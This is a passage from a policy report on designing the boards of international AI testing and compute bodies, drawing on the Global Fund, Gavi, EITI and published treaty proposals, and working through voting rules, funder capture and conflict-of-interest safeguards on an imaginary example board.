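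Arbitrators can also be wrong, and a government that loses may leave. The ILO took less risk by asking for a non-binding opinion. That was reasonable for a treaty with 158 parties, but an AI body that needs an answer within a month has less use for advice its members can dispute for another year.

### Early signs of deadlock

Deadlock usually develops over several meetings, and in the ILO's case it took 23 years from the first challenge to the breakdown. A chair or secretariat can watch for these signs:

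- Members argue about the agenda or the order of business for more than an hour or two before they reach any decision.
- One side refuses to settle an easy matter until the other gives way on a hard one.
- The same item appears at three meetings in a row without a change in anyone's position.
- Points of order, legal opinions and complaints about who drafted a document take up more time than its content.
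- A group stops disputing what the experts found and starts disputing their right to find it, as the employers did at the ILO.
- Official reports no longer mention a subject that everyone knows to be in dispute.
- A contributor ties its next payment to a change in the rules.

None of these signs proves that a board is stuck. Members may have good reasons to question an agenda or an expert's mandate, and a contributor may have a legitimate complaint about how the body spends its money. The third sign is the easiest to measure, so the secretariat could list beside each agenda item the number of meetings at which members have already discussed it. On the example board, an item discussed at three meetings should already have gone through a small group and a vote. If it had not, the chair would have to explain why in writing.

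## Guarding the board against capture

A board may decide quickly because one interest controls it. Fair rules on seats and majorities don't prevent such control on their own, because much of a member's influence comes from outside the vote. A funder can threaten to leave, outsiders can influence who fills another group's seats, well-staffed members can dominate colleagues who had no time to read the papers, and a member can have a private interest in the result. These routes to capture need different safeguards.

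### A funder that threatens to leave

In June 2024 the United States promised Gavi, the vaccine fund, at least $1.58 billion over five years. On 25 June 2025 the new administration's health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Gavi's donor conference in Brussels that the country would pay nothing more until Gavi had regained the public's trust. He accused Gavi of neglecting vaccine safety and criticised an older vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough that it supplies to poorer countries. Gavi replied that it had full confidence in the vaccine and followed the advice of the World Health Organization's immunisation experts.

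The conference raised a little over $9 billion of the $11.9 billion that Gavi wanted for 2026–2030. The American pledge would have covered about 13 per cent of that target. In July, Gavi's board scaled back its plans to fit a budget of about $10 billion.

The American demand later became more specific. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the US government wanted Gavi to phase out vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, as a condition of funding. The World Health Organization considers thimerosal safe, and it lets clinics use multi-dose vials, which are cheaper and take up less refrigerator space. Gavi answered that its board would have to decide on any such change, guided by scientific consensus.

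The United States offered Gavi money on the condition that it give a particular answer to a technical question. The United States could not have imposed this condition by voting, since all the contributing governments together held only five of the 27 votes on Gavi's board in 2022. In its reply, Gavi kept the matter within its normal procedure, but its board members would still know how much money a refusal might cost.

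A board can act without a large funder's support. In February 2026 the Global Fund's board set aside $260 million for "catalytic investments", which support priorities that ordinary country grants may miss. The United States did not support the decision, according to unnamed sources cited in *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting* (Djoko Kamgain, 2026). The vote alone does not show what concessions, if any, the United States had won beforehand.

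The obvious safeguard is to limit any one funder's share of the budget. For most of the Global Fund's history, US law has barred the American government from supplying more than 33 per cent of total contributions. Congress wanted other countries to pay their share, but the limit also made the Fund less dependent on its largest donor.

Limiting the share of the budget that any one member can pay can be expensive. Suppose one member pays 40 per cent of an AI testing body's €24 million annual budget, or €9.6 million. If the body lowers the limit to 20 per cent and nobody else pays more, the other members' €14.4 million must cover 80 per cent of the new budget. The budget then falls by €6 million a year to €18 million, of which the largest member pays €3.6 million.

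The body could instead accept the extra €6 million a year but put it in a reserve. After 18 months the reserve would hold €9 million, enough to run the smaller programme for half a year. If the largest member then left, the reserve could replace its €3.6 million annual contribution for two and a half years. While building the reserve, the body would do less testing than its income allows.

The founders should also bar the secretariat from accepting money on condition that the body changes a test method or verdict. A funder could still make the demand in private, so the secretariat should have to publish any condition it receives, even if it refuses the money.

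### Who fills another group's seats

Governments, companies and civil society share the board of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative. In February 2016, civil society delegates walked out of its members' meeting in Lima in a dispute over who would represent them on the board. Publish What You Pay, an international network of campaign groups, had organised the selection. Its supporters argued that civil society had to be free to choose its own representatives, while critics thought one network had too much control over seats meant for civil society as a whole.

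If governments or companies can reject civil society's candidates, they can keep out the members most likely to oppose them. But a civil society network that runs the selection can also keep out groups that disagree with it, and the board then hears from only one part of civil society.

The Initiative's voting rule makes control of a few seats valuable. If the board can't reach consensus, a motion needs a large overall majority that includes at least a third of the votes in each constituency. Civil society has five seats, so a company that placed two friendly people in them could meet that constituency's threshold even if the other three members opposed the motion.

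The same calculation gives the number of seats an outsider would need to control on the example board. Under *no group opposed*, four of the six non-state members can block a motion, so an outsider who controls three of them leaves the others too few to block. Under *every group in favour*, three members can block, so the outsider needs to control four. Because two developers already sit in the group, a developer interest might need only one more seat in the first case and two in the second.

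Letting each constituency choose its own board members does not guarantee a fair selection. Morrow Sodali's *The Global Fund 2023-24 Governance Performance Assessment* (2024), an outside review of the Fund's board, found that constituencies' written rules ranged in length from one page to more than 60. Some constituencies had not updated theirs since at least 2017, and some did not share them with the secretariat. Constituencies chose board members by rotation, by open call or according to how much each country paid.

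*The Global Fund Governance Performance Assessment* (Nestor, Genberg and colleagues, 2021) reported that some constituencies nominated only one person for a committee to make sure they got a seat. The ethics committee was supposed to compare candidates' skills, but in these cases it had nobody to compare them with, and one interviewee wondered whether it was just a "rubberstamp".

A reasonable compromise would let each group write its own election rules within minimum standards that the founders set. The standards could include an open call for candidates, a public list of eligible voters and term limits. Each group would have to publish its rules before nominations opened. An outside election officer should hear complaints, rather than the board's chair or the other groups.

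The weakest point in electing the civil society seats is the list of voters, because a developer could fund a dozen small organisations and have them all register. The rules could exclude organisations that receive more than, say, 10 per cent of their income from AI companies. But this would also exclude some genuine groups in poorer countries, where company grants may be among the few available.

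### Members without staff

All members of the Global Fund's board receive the same papers, but some have far more help with them. Morrow Sodali found that some donors employ teams to summarise the papers and draft statements, and that their board members often do board work as part of their ordinary job. Many members on the recipient side do it on top of another job. The papers should arrive three weeks before a meeting, but one interviewee said it was unmanageable to send 600 pages to ten countries that have to translate and comment on them.

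The Fund gives recipient constituencies money for a coordinator's salary, travel, meetings and outside technical advice. Some said this did not cover their costs. In some constituencies the board member also appoints the coordinator, who may then work mainly for that member and give the other countries little help.

The survey in the same assessment was more favourable than the interviews. Members rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that both sides take part in decisions in a balanced way averaged 1.08 among donors and 0.81 among recipient-side members. The statement that board members are comfortable challenging one another in meetings averaged 0.50 on the recipient side and only 0.08 among donors, down from 0.86 in 2021. These scores don't suggest that only poorer delegations see a problem, though the donors may have been thinking of their colleagues'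 silence as much as their own.

The secretariat can gain influence the same way a well-staffed donor can. Nestor and colleagues observed that the Fund's permanent staff know much more about the organisation than board members, who soon leave. Staff also gave the chairs of the board and its committees very detailed guidance on running meetings. This made procedures more consistent, but it discouraged chairs from taking the lead, and some members saw it as a way for the secretariat to keep control.

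Shorter board papers would help everyone, especially if each one listed the options and who would gain or lose from them. But staff who choose what to leave out get some influence over the decision, and members who distrust them ask for more detail. Morrow Sodali found complaints at the Fund that papers were too long and that they lacked detail, sometimes from the same constituencies.

Poorer delegations can also share the work of preparing for meetings. The Global Fund's two African constituencies, which share a support office, took a joint position on behalf of 46 countries at the board's July 2026 meeting, according to the African Constituency's *Africa's Voice at the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026). Such coordination can lead to bloc voting, but it also lets small countries defend a position that none of them could have prepared alone.

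### Do constituency interests obstruct decisions?

Both assessments asked whether members of the Global Fund's board put their constituencies before the Fund.

| | 2021 assessment | 2024 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 80 (86% of those invited) | 128 (69%) |
| Interviews | 31 | 49 |
| Statement | Constituency interests do not get in the way of decisions that best serve the Fund | Members act for the Fund as a whole rather than for particular constituencies |
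| Average score, from −2 to 2 | 0.2 | 0.07 |

This statement received the lowest score in the survey in both years. The fall from 0.2 to 0.07 is not good evidence of a decline, because the wording changed and the second survey included more kinds of people, including constituency coordinators and delegates. Both teams also watched board and committee meetings, but the 2020 meetings were all online.

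Board members and staff gave very different answers, which the averages don't show. In 2024, 52 per cent of board members agreed that members act for the Fund as a whole and 27 per cent disagreed. Among senior secretariat staff, 9 per cent agreed and 55 per cent disagreed. About three quarters of board members also thought that they and their colleagues struck the right balance between the two loyalties. The staff group was small and had its own complaint about unclear instructions from the board, but board members were assessing themselves.

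According to Morrow Sodali, constituency loyalties mostly weaken the board's ability to choose between priorities. Members read prepared statements, which leaves little time for discussion. The Fund based its strategy for 2023–2028 on raising $18 billion but raised $15.7 billion, and the board did not adjust its priorities to the smaller sum. One interviewee said 20 constituencies asked managers to prioritise 20 different things without discussing them with one another.

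No single group controlled the result, so this is not capture in the usual sense. But when a board avoids choosing, the secretariat has to choose for it. The assessment found that staff could seem more responsive to donors because they needed continued funding. A group may therefore be disadvantaged when staff decide which programmes go first, even if it lost nothing in the board's decisions.

Rivers, whose organisation, Aidspan, takes no money from the Fund, judged the board more harshly in 2014. He said it consistently performed its routine work inadequately, and he thought that bloc voting had made motions too easy to stop. The Global Fund's own *Governance Effectiveness* (2026), a discussion paper for the board's July meeting, describes the governance model as "broadly effective". The paper contains no new survey and relies on the 2024 assessment. The Fund's legal department and the leaders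 of its ethics committee had a chance to comment on that assessment's report.

Morrow Sodali found the board effective at overseeing risks, raising money and controlling how the Fund spends it. That finding is compatible with Rivers's view that blocs make it hard to settle differences. The 2026 paper reports that members had discussed whether the division between donors and recipients might need rethinking, and it warns against weakening the recipients' voice. Neither assessment compared members' votes with their constituencies' instructions, so the evidence that loyalties affect decisions is mainly opinion.

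Both Rivers and Nestor et al. suggested adding independent members. Nestor et al. would require a supermajority to appoint them but only a simple majority to dismiss them, so that constituencies could remove someone who turned out to be biased. This seems backwards for an AI testing body. A simple majority could dismiss an independent member because it disliked their vote on a dangerous model, so dismissal should be at least as hard as appointment.

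### Members with a private interest

A board member may have to balance the interests of their employer or home country, their constituency and the institution. The Global Fund's private-sector constituency tells its board member to represent the constituency, not the member's own company. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce when the company and the constituency want the same thing.

Aid can create a conflict of interest that declaring jobs and shareholdings would not reveal. Many donors on the Fund's board also give money directly to governments on the recipient side. Many recipient constituencies told Morrow Sodali that they had to be careful what they said in meetings to protect this funding, and this may have a "chilling" effect on debate. Requiring every member with this conflict to stand aside would leave much of the recipient side without a vote.

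The Global Fund's ethics office reported no known unaddressed breaches for 2025 (Global Fund, 2026). This is reassuring about ordinary misconduct, but an ethics report would not record a delegate's silence as a breach if she kept quiet to protect her country's aid, because she would have broken no rule.

The same conflict could arise on an AI board. Suppose a developer plans to build a data centre in a country that holds one of the example board's regional seats. That country's delegate might hesitate to support publishing the power-grid finding about the developer's model, even if nobody had mentioned the data centre. The rules should therefore require governments to declare large investments by a developer as well as their delegates' personal interests.

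Each member would publicly declare any jobs, job offers, contracts or research grants from AI companies, and any shares in them, before taking a seat and once a year after that. The declaration would cover the member's household and employer. Members would have to report any new interest before the next vote it affected.

An ethics officer from outside the board should decide which members must recuse themselves. If the board decided, a majority could exclude an opponent before a close vote. A member with a conflict of interest should also not receive the confidential papers, because a developer's representative who has read a draft finding could share it with the developer even after leaving the room for the discussion.

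It is harder to decide how remote an interest must be before a member can vote despite it. On the example board, any state that hosts a leading developer benefits when a foreign competitor's model fails a test. If all such states had to recuse themselves, the first group might have only the large contributors left. Only the home government and the developers should therefore have to recuse themselves, while members with weaker interests would declare them and vote.

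Board members should wait a year after leaving the board before taking a job with a developer, and developers' staff should wait a year after leaving their employer before taking an evaluator or civil society seat. The waiting period would deter some good candidates. The body might also have to pay a former member's salary for part of that year, especially if the member came from a small organisation.

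### Evidence from other shared institutions

*Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a critical 2020 study by the research group MSI Integrity, examined 40 international initiatives in which companies and civil society, sometimes with governments, set standards for business conduct. It drew on about a decade of the group's research, including a database of the initiatives' rules and governance. Only about one in eight initiatives gave board seats to the people their standards were supposed to protect, such as workers or communities near a mine.

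MSI Integrity concluded that multi-stakeholder initiatives had not been effective at holding companies to account or protecting people's rights, though they could be useful for dialogue and learning. It argued that they should not replace public regulation. An AI body that depends on developers' cooperation could have the same serious weaknesses.

The study's method is better at identifying weak rules than at measuring their effects. Few of the initiatives had good evidence on results, and the study had no comparison group of similar industries without an initiative. The 40 bodies also mostly set standards for companies, whereas the Global Fund and Gavi distribute money. An AI testing body that examines models itself would have more direct evidence than one that relies on companies' reports, as long as developers keep giving it access.

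*Legitimacy in 21st-Century Polylateralism* (Lambin, Yeates and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about health funds. It compared Gavi, the Global Fund and the Global Financing Facility with two sets of principles for development aid. One set came from a 2011 forum in Busan, South Korea, which also led to the Global Partnership for Effective Development Cooperation. The partnership is meant to let governments, companies and civil society work together as equals.

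The three funds did well on expertise and attention to results but fell short on democratic participation and fairness. Lambin and colleagues attributed this largely to boards that give funders and partners from richer countries too much influence. At the Global Financing Facility, for example, a recipient country can vote only if it uses the facility's model to fund the facility's priorities from its own budget.

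The study's evidence includes published documents and 15 interviews, eight with current or former senior fund officials and seven with academic and policy experts. Recipient governments and affected communities were not interviewed as separate groups, which is a weakness in a study of whether they have enough say. Still, its findings match the Global Fund's assessments that equal votes do not give members equal influence if some of them also control the money.

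### Safeguards against AI developers

A developer could use all four routes at once by paying part of the testing body's budget, funding organisations that elect civil society members, lending engineers to the secretariat and voting on rules for its own products. The table gives the main costs of five safeguards for a body with a budget of €24 million.

| Safeguard | What it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
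| Recusal | Votes on a member's own interests | Less expertise in the room and fewer votes available |
| Pooled levy | Conditions attached to a developer's payment | Some developers may refuse to take part |
| 20% limit on any funder's share | Dependence on one funder | Up to €6 million a year in the earlier example |
| Paid support for poorer delegations | Advantages in staff and information | About €1.2 million a year |
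| Published votes | Hidden deals and unexplained changes of position | Less room for compromise and a risk of retaliation |

*A pooled levy* charges developers by a formula and puts the money into a common fund. The board should set the formula for three years at a time, and developers should owe the same amount regardless of test results.

Pooling doesn't help much if one company provides most of the money. Suppose five developers together pay €12 million, half the budget, in proportion to their revenue, and the largest earns 45 per cent of their combined revenue. It would pay €5.4 million, or 22.5 per cent of the budget. Limiting each company to 20 per cent of the budget would reduce this to €4.8 million and leave the other four to find another €600,000. They may object to paying a higher share of their revenue than a richer competitor.

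It would be safer for a voluntary body to test a model even if its developer has not paid, and to suspend the developer's vote until it does. If the body tested only models whose developers had paid, a developer that expected a bad result could avoid both the fee and the test.

*Paid support* should go to the six regional seats and the two civil society seats. Each seat would receive €150,000 a year for a coordinator, translation and travel, at a total cost of €1.2 million, or 5 per cent of the budget. The money should come from the general budget, because a developer or rich government that paid for a delegation's staff would gain a new way to influence that delegation. The whole constituency should choose the coordinator, so that the coordinator does not work only for the board member.

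The cost would be easier to justify if the founders also checked whether the support worked. The Global Fund spent $200,000 a year assessing its board and committees before it revised the process (Global Fund, 2019). An AI body could pay for an outside assessment every three years and have the assessors examine votes as well as opinions. They could check, for example, how often regional members changed position after a developer announced an investment in their country.

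Publishing votes would make this possible, but it could also expose poorer members to pressure. A delegate worried about losing aid or a data centre may vote more freely in private. Publishing each vote three months later would not remove this risk, but it would give members some time to explain a compromise at home.

The example board should publish how each member voted on budgets, general rules and motions to withhold a finding, alongside that member's declared interests. Straw polls, small-group negotiations and ballots for chief executive could stay private. The secretariat might have to delay publishing votes on a motion to withhold until the danger had passed, because the list of votes and interests could reveal which developer was involved.

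None of these safeguards stops a developer from withholding its next model. A contract can make this harder by requiring the developer to give 12 months' notice before ending access and to allow testing during that time. Some developers would sign only if the notice period were shorter. If a developer leaves after an unfavourable finding, the body should publish the withdrawal date and list the developer's newer models that it has not tested, so that governments and customers know which of the models they use have not been independently checked.

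## Testing proposed boards for AI evaluation and compute

Researchers and the UN have published several designs for the boards of shared AI bodies. The table describes six of them in the same terms. "Open" means the proposal leaves the choice to the founders.

| Proposal | Main job | Who votes | What a motion needs | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI (2025) | Pay for basic AI capacity in poorer countries | Donors, UN bodies, beneficiaries and others; numbers open | Open | Possible donors |
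| Tiered network of safety institutes (2024) | Share test methods and some results | Countries with established institutes | Open | Observers |
| Evaluation consortium (2023) | Accredit evaluators and assign their work | Perhaps only members without a conflict of interest | Open | Perhaps members without an active say |
| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | Build advanced AI jointly | Countries, by equity | More than half; for major decisions, two thirds of votes and two thirds of founders | Shareholders without votes |
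| Two-member council | Stop the development of superintelligence | The United States and China at first | Consensus | No seats |
| Fifteen-member council | Stop the development of superintelligence | Five permanent and ten elected states | More than half; two thirds to appoint or recall the director-general | No seats |

Chairs get little attention in these designs. The fifteen-member council would elect its own chair and vice-chair, but the designs for the Global Fund for AI and the institute network do not specify how a chair would be chosen.

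### The Global Fund for AI

In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the Secretary-General set out the option of a fund to pay for computing power, data, models and training in countries that have almost none. The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and close once it had met its goals. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other stakeholders, including beneficiaries, would guide its operations. Independent technical panels would assess investments, and smaller donors and civil society could give their views through an advisory group.

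A single pooled fund should cost less to run than many small ones, and it could reach countries that existing promises do not cover. Even if a planned African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, recent announcements might still leave out 48 vulnerable states elsewhere.

The United Nations recommends the older, health-focused Global Fund as a model. But civil society votes on that fund's board, whereas in the proposed fund it seems to get only a place in the advisory group. One suggestion for financing the proposed fund is that large technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower one. Platforms that gave that much would be among the largest donors, and donors sit on the steering committee, so the founders would need an explicit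 rule on whether a company's donation can earn it a seat.

Progress on the fund has been slow. A year after the UN adopted its Global Digital Compact, Guterres promised to begin consultations "soon" with governments and potential funders (*Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*). In February 2026 he was still arguing for the fund.

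### Who counts as a full member

Adan and colleagues would give votes in the network only to countries with established safety institutes. A larger network would have more money and legitimacy, but some new members might lack the expertise or cybersecurity for its most sensitive work. Companies could join working groups that need their knowledge, but not one that sets the network's priorities. Before admitting companies as observers, the network could also require them to keep the safety commitments they made at the White House and in Seoul.

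Adan and colleagues advise against sharing unreleased models with the whole network, partly because the network has much less power over a company than the company's home government does. They do not specify what majority the network would need to make a decision. If all ten initial members qualified to vote, a simple majority would take six votes and a two-thirds majority seven. Under consensus, any one of them could block a decision.

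The weakness of this design is that member countries decide what counts as an "established" institute, and countries outside have no vote on the test they have to pass. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that international AI frameworks more generally are gaining momentum without most countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Their exclusion can affect what a body tests as well as who votes. The African Union's AI strategy, which Okolo and Raji describe, lists environmental harm and threats to African values among its four main risks. A club of established institutes would probably put cyberattacks first and might never assess data centres' water use.

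In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a body that includes both developers and outside evaluators. They feared that developers who choose their own evaluators would favour lenient ones. The consortium could instead accredit evaluators, assign them work and set their prices, so that enough of them specialised in less popular risks. Members with a real or perceived conflict of interest could join but not take an active part in decisions.

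To decide which evaluators should vote, a board would need to know which ones have a conflict of interest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six outside evaluators as of September 2023 but could name the partners of only two, marking the other four "unknown". The board would first have to find out who paid these organisations. The first set of standards would also need consensus among stakeholders. If the founders counted developers as stakeholders, any one developer could block a strict standard at the start, when the body most needs one.

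Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave the voting rule open but suggest borrowing from CERN, the European physics laboratory. Major funders and states settle CERN's budget and general aims, while researchers control much of the daily work. Members pay according to national income but have one vote each. Those that pay more have sometimes tried to gain more influence, mostly without success. This is encouraging, but an AI evaluation is more likely than a physics result to embarrass a country that funds it.

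### An Intelsat for advanced AI

The satellite consortium Intelsat gave the United States most of the votes but required it to get other members' support for important decisions. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that a similar arrangement could work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that Intelsat shows a country can gain from sharing a technology it could have built alone. AGI here means AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

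Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a design for a project that would build AI as well as test it, and would pool more computing power than any other body discussed here. The suggested founders are the United States and eight allies: the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent to other countries, companies and individuals.

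Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need at least five others to agree, and any four founders could block a major decision.

The United States could pass the money test alone, depending on how the charter counts shares. The nine founders together hold 67 per cent, barely two thirds. But companies can own shares without having votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the charter counted only the other shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent. That would meet the two-thirds requirement, and only the separate count of founders would restrain it.

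The allies' influence also depends on how a major decision is defined. Forethought names three kinds: the aims the developers build into a model, the release of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its deployment. Members could easily disagree about whether lending a model to an army for a trial counts as deployment. If a simple majority settles such disputes, the United States decides when it needs its allies' agreement. It would be safer to have outside arbitrators settle them.

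The design's best feature is that it backs votes with physical control. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, leaders of every founding member would have access to shutdown switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. A member that lost a vote couldn't simply seize the machines on its territory and carry on.

Forethought concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and that adding members would make secrets harder to keep. A reader's comment on the online version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests that the difficulty of stopping the technology from spreading might be enough to make the proposal unworkable. The plan for renegotiation is also weak. Intelsat's later agreement capped the American vote at 40 per cent, and Forethought would likewise replace its first treaty within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if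 that came sooner. By then the United States might need its allies much less, so the founding members should settle the later voting shares at the start.

### Two treaties to stop superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting work towards AI that far exceeds human abilities, which they think could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would ban the largest training runs and require inspections of large clusters of AI chips. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Each country could also veto decisions by the technical body that coordinates the inspections.

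They argue that no limit can work without both countries, and that a smaller group can change the rules faster. Each of the two would also keep its own means of checking on the other. Other countries could sign the agreement, and the council could invite some of them to its discussions or admit them as members later.

A council of two countries has no third member to mediate or cast a deciding vote. Deadlock would do less harm here than on most boards, because the ban stays in force if the members can't agree. But Scher and colleagues expect better methods to make models of the same training size more capable, so a fixed limit would gradually become too loose. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten it immediately for thirty days, after which either country could undo the change. Their article on the council does not bar the director-general from adopting the same change again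 on day 31. The council also needs consensus to adopt a budget and appoint the director-general, and the article provides no fallback if the members can't agree on either.

A closely related draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a much broader council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, and the other ten members would serve two-year terms. If the council failed to reach consensus on a substantive matter within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting would decide.

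Eight votes are a majority of the fifteen-member council, so the ten elected members could order an inspection of an American or Chinese data centre even if all five permanent members objected. The council can meet if ten members are present, and six votes would be enough at a meeting of ten if everyone voted. Any six members could prevent a meeting by staying away.

This council can act, but the two countries it most needs may refuse to join. According to Forethought's historical survey, states first accepted majority voting in nineteenth-century technical unions, which had narrow powers and mostly expert delegates. Obeying an order to open a data centre to foreign inspectors is a much bigger concession.

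In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) propose a UN platform with universal membership and a mandate from the General Assembly. They choose the UN because it brings together nearly 200 governments and can balance their interests. The platform would set standards and have some power to oversee compliance. They warn that large technology companies could capture public policy, though their own contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. A General Assembly mandate would give the platform legitimacy, but its founders would still have to choose a smaller board for urgent decisions, which would reopen the arguments over seats.

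### Four decisions for the example board

None of these bodies has votes to study, so the rest of this test uses the imaginary example board. Its votes are illustrations, not predictions, and many are close because the two rules differ most when opinion is divided. *No group opposed* requires two thirds of all votes and no majority against in any group, while *every group in favour* requires more than half of each group.

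The table gives votes for and against. Some totals are below eighteen because members with a direct interest have left the room.

| Motion | Hosts and contributors | Regional states | Non-state members | No group opposed | Every group in favour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Publish the finding | 2–3 | 4–2 | 4–0 | Fails | Fails |
| Withhold the finding during repairs | 4–1 | 3–3 | 3–1 | Passes | Fails |
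| Narrow the disclosure rule | 6–0 | 3–3 | 3–3 | Passes | Fails |
| Cut every programme equally | 6–0 | 2–4 | 2–4 | Fails | Fails |
| Cut less and use the reserve | 3–3 | 5–1 | 4–2 | Passes | Fails |
| Halve the share of computing hours for poorer countries | 6–0 | 1–5 | 1–3 | Fails | Fails |
| Halve that share but add two projects | 5–1 | 3–3 | 3–1 | Passes | Fails |
| Relax the income limit for evaluators | 4–2 | 5–1 | 3–3 | Passes | Fails |

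### An adverse finding

Suppose the power-grid finding concerns a model from a country that pays a fifth of the testing body's budget. The home government and both developers leave the room, and fifteen members vote. If the vote were on whether to publish, three hosts and contributors who fear for the budget could block publication under either rule, even with ten members in favour. The example board avoids this by publishing automatically.

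Suppose grid operators ask for time to make repairs, and ten members think this reasonable and vote to withhold the finding. The *no group opposed* rule would let them withhold it indefinitely. Under the *every group in favour* rule, which the example board uses for this decision, the motion fails because the regional states are tied. One more regional vote in favour would pass the motion, and a rich funder may be able to offer a member something in return for that vote.

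The board should be able to withhold a finding for only 60 days, renewable once. Someone who bought a vote could then delay publication by at most 120 days. The secretariat could warn the operators privately on the first day. If they hadn't finished the repairs after 120 days, the published finding would leave out the details an attacker needs.

The funder's government has an easier route. Its allies could propose a general rule that no public finding about critical infrastructure may name a model. The home government and both developers can vote on a general rule, and only *no group opposed* applies. The motion passes with twelve votes, from all six hosts and contributors, three regional states, the two developers and one evaluator. The new rule then covers the finding that the board has just failed to withhold. To prevent this, any change to the disclosure rule should apply only to models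 that developers submit after the vote.

### A funder that stops paying

The same government then stops paying its annual contribution of €4.8 million, which leaves the testing body with €19.2 million of its €24 million budget. The government keeps its seat, its vote on the budget and its influence over the other contributors because it hosts a leading developer.

The secretariat first proposes equal cuts to every programme. The hosts and contributors agree, since none of them wants to pay more. Four regional states object because the cuts would reduce paid support for their delegations, and the evaluators and civil society members object to the cuts in testing. The motion fails under both rules, and the old budget continues by default. A reserve of €12 million would cover the gap for two and a half years, ignoring inflation, so nobody has to compromise until the money has nearly run out.

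A second proposal makes smaller cuts and draws on the reserve. It passes with exactly twelve votes under *no group opposed*, but three of the hosts and contributors, including the government that caused the shortfall, can block it under *every group in favour*. A state that stops paying its agreed contribution should therefore lose its vote on the budget until it resumes paying. Without that government's vote, the hosts and contributors would favour the proposal by three to two, and it would pass under both rules.

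The default budget also needs to change. After a funder leaves, it could fall each year to the expected income plus a third of the remaining reserve. That gives €23.2 million in the first year, €21.9 million in the second and €21.0 million in the third. The body would have time to look for another funder, but each year of delay would shrink its budget. A rich country that wants less testing could still reduce it by withholding its contribution.

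### Scarce computing time

In the next case, the board governs a compute facility. A fault reduces the available time from 10 million processor-hours a quarter to 6 million. The facility reserves 30 per cent of its hours for countries without a large computer, and the hosts propose halving this share to 15 per cent. The reserve would fall from 3 million hours to 900,000, a loss of 70 per cent, while everyone else would lose 27 per cent. Both developers leave the vote because they have applied for time, and the regional states defeat the motion under either rule.

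The hosts then add two large projects in the countries of two regional members. Those members now vote for the motion, as do two researchers whose universities would take part, but one contributor now votes against it because the projects would use hours it wants. The motion gets eleven of sixteen votes and passes under the *no group opposed* rule. A member who represents 27 African countries could in this way give up those countries' reserved hours in exchange for a project in one of them. The *every group in favour* rule would block the deal, but it would also block many honest changes to the shares.

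A better remedy is for the board to set the shares once a year, before applications open, so that members can't know which projects will gain. In a shortage, every share should shrink by the same percentage, which here would leave 1.8 million hours for the reserve and 4.2 million for everyone else.

Routine approvals can also stall. The example board approves the monthly list of projects by the no-objection procedure, so four members of one group can object and defer the list to the next meeting, perhaps three months away. After the fault, each idle month would waste 2 million hours. The list should therefore take effect on a fixed date even if members object, and a successful objection should change only later months.

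### An evaluator with a paying client

An evaluator earns 40 per cent of its income from a developer on the board. The rules exclude any evaluator that earns more than 25 per cent from one developer, so the separate accreditation panel rejects its application. The case is difficult because this firm is the only applicant that can test models in Swahili and Hindi.

If the board decided the case itself, the developers and evaluators would have to recuse themselves. That would leave only two civil society members in the non-state group, and either could block the application under the *every group in favour* rule. Recusal works poorly when it removes most of a group, which is another reason to leave the decision to the panel.

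The firm's supporters propose raising the income limit to 50 per cent instead. Five regional states agree because they want tests in their languages. The two developers and one evaluator with a similar client also vote for the change. The motion passes under *no group opposed*. The developers needed only one ally to tie the vote within the non-state group and cancel the group's protection, as they did when the board narrowed the disclosure rule.

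Developers should therefore speak but not vote on rules for testing, disclosure and accreditation. That would leave sixteen voting members, so a two-thirds majority would need eleven votes. If nobody else changed their vote, the motion on income and the earlier one on disclosure would each get ten votes and fail, with three of the four remaining non-state members against. However, developers would lose a vote they value, and some may refuse to submit models. Founders who can't accept that risk could keep the developers' votes and require *every group in favour* for these rules, but the rules would then be much harder to update.

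The panel could accredit the firm only for older, less capable models, for which other evaluators have already validated the tests. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest a similar division, with the best evaluators working on the most advanced systems. The firm should never test its client's models. It also shouldn't be the only evaluator of models from the client's direct competitors, since it might gain from a harsh verdict. A second evaluator could repeat a sample of the firm's work. The body could also pay other evaluators to hire Swahili and Hindi speakers.

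### A checklist for draft charters

Anyone with a draft charter and a list of members can work through these questions in an afternoon. Writing real names beside the seats helps, because a rule that seems fair between "Group A" and "Group B" may seem less fair between a rich government and a country that depends on its aid.

1. **What happens if the vote fails?** Check this separately for publication, the budget, the danger threshold and the appointment of the chief executive. A missing fallback favours whoever can wait longest.
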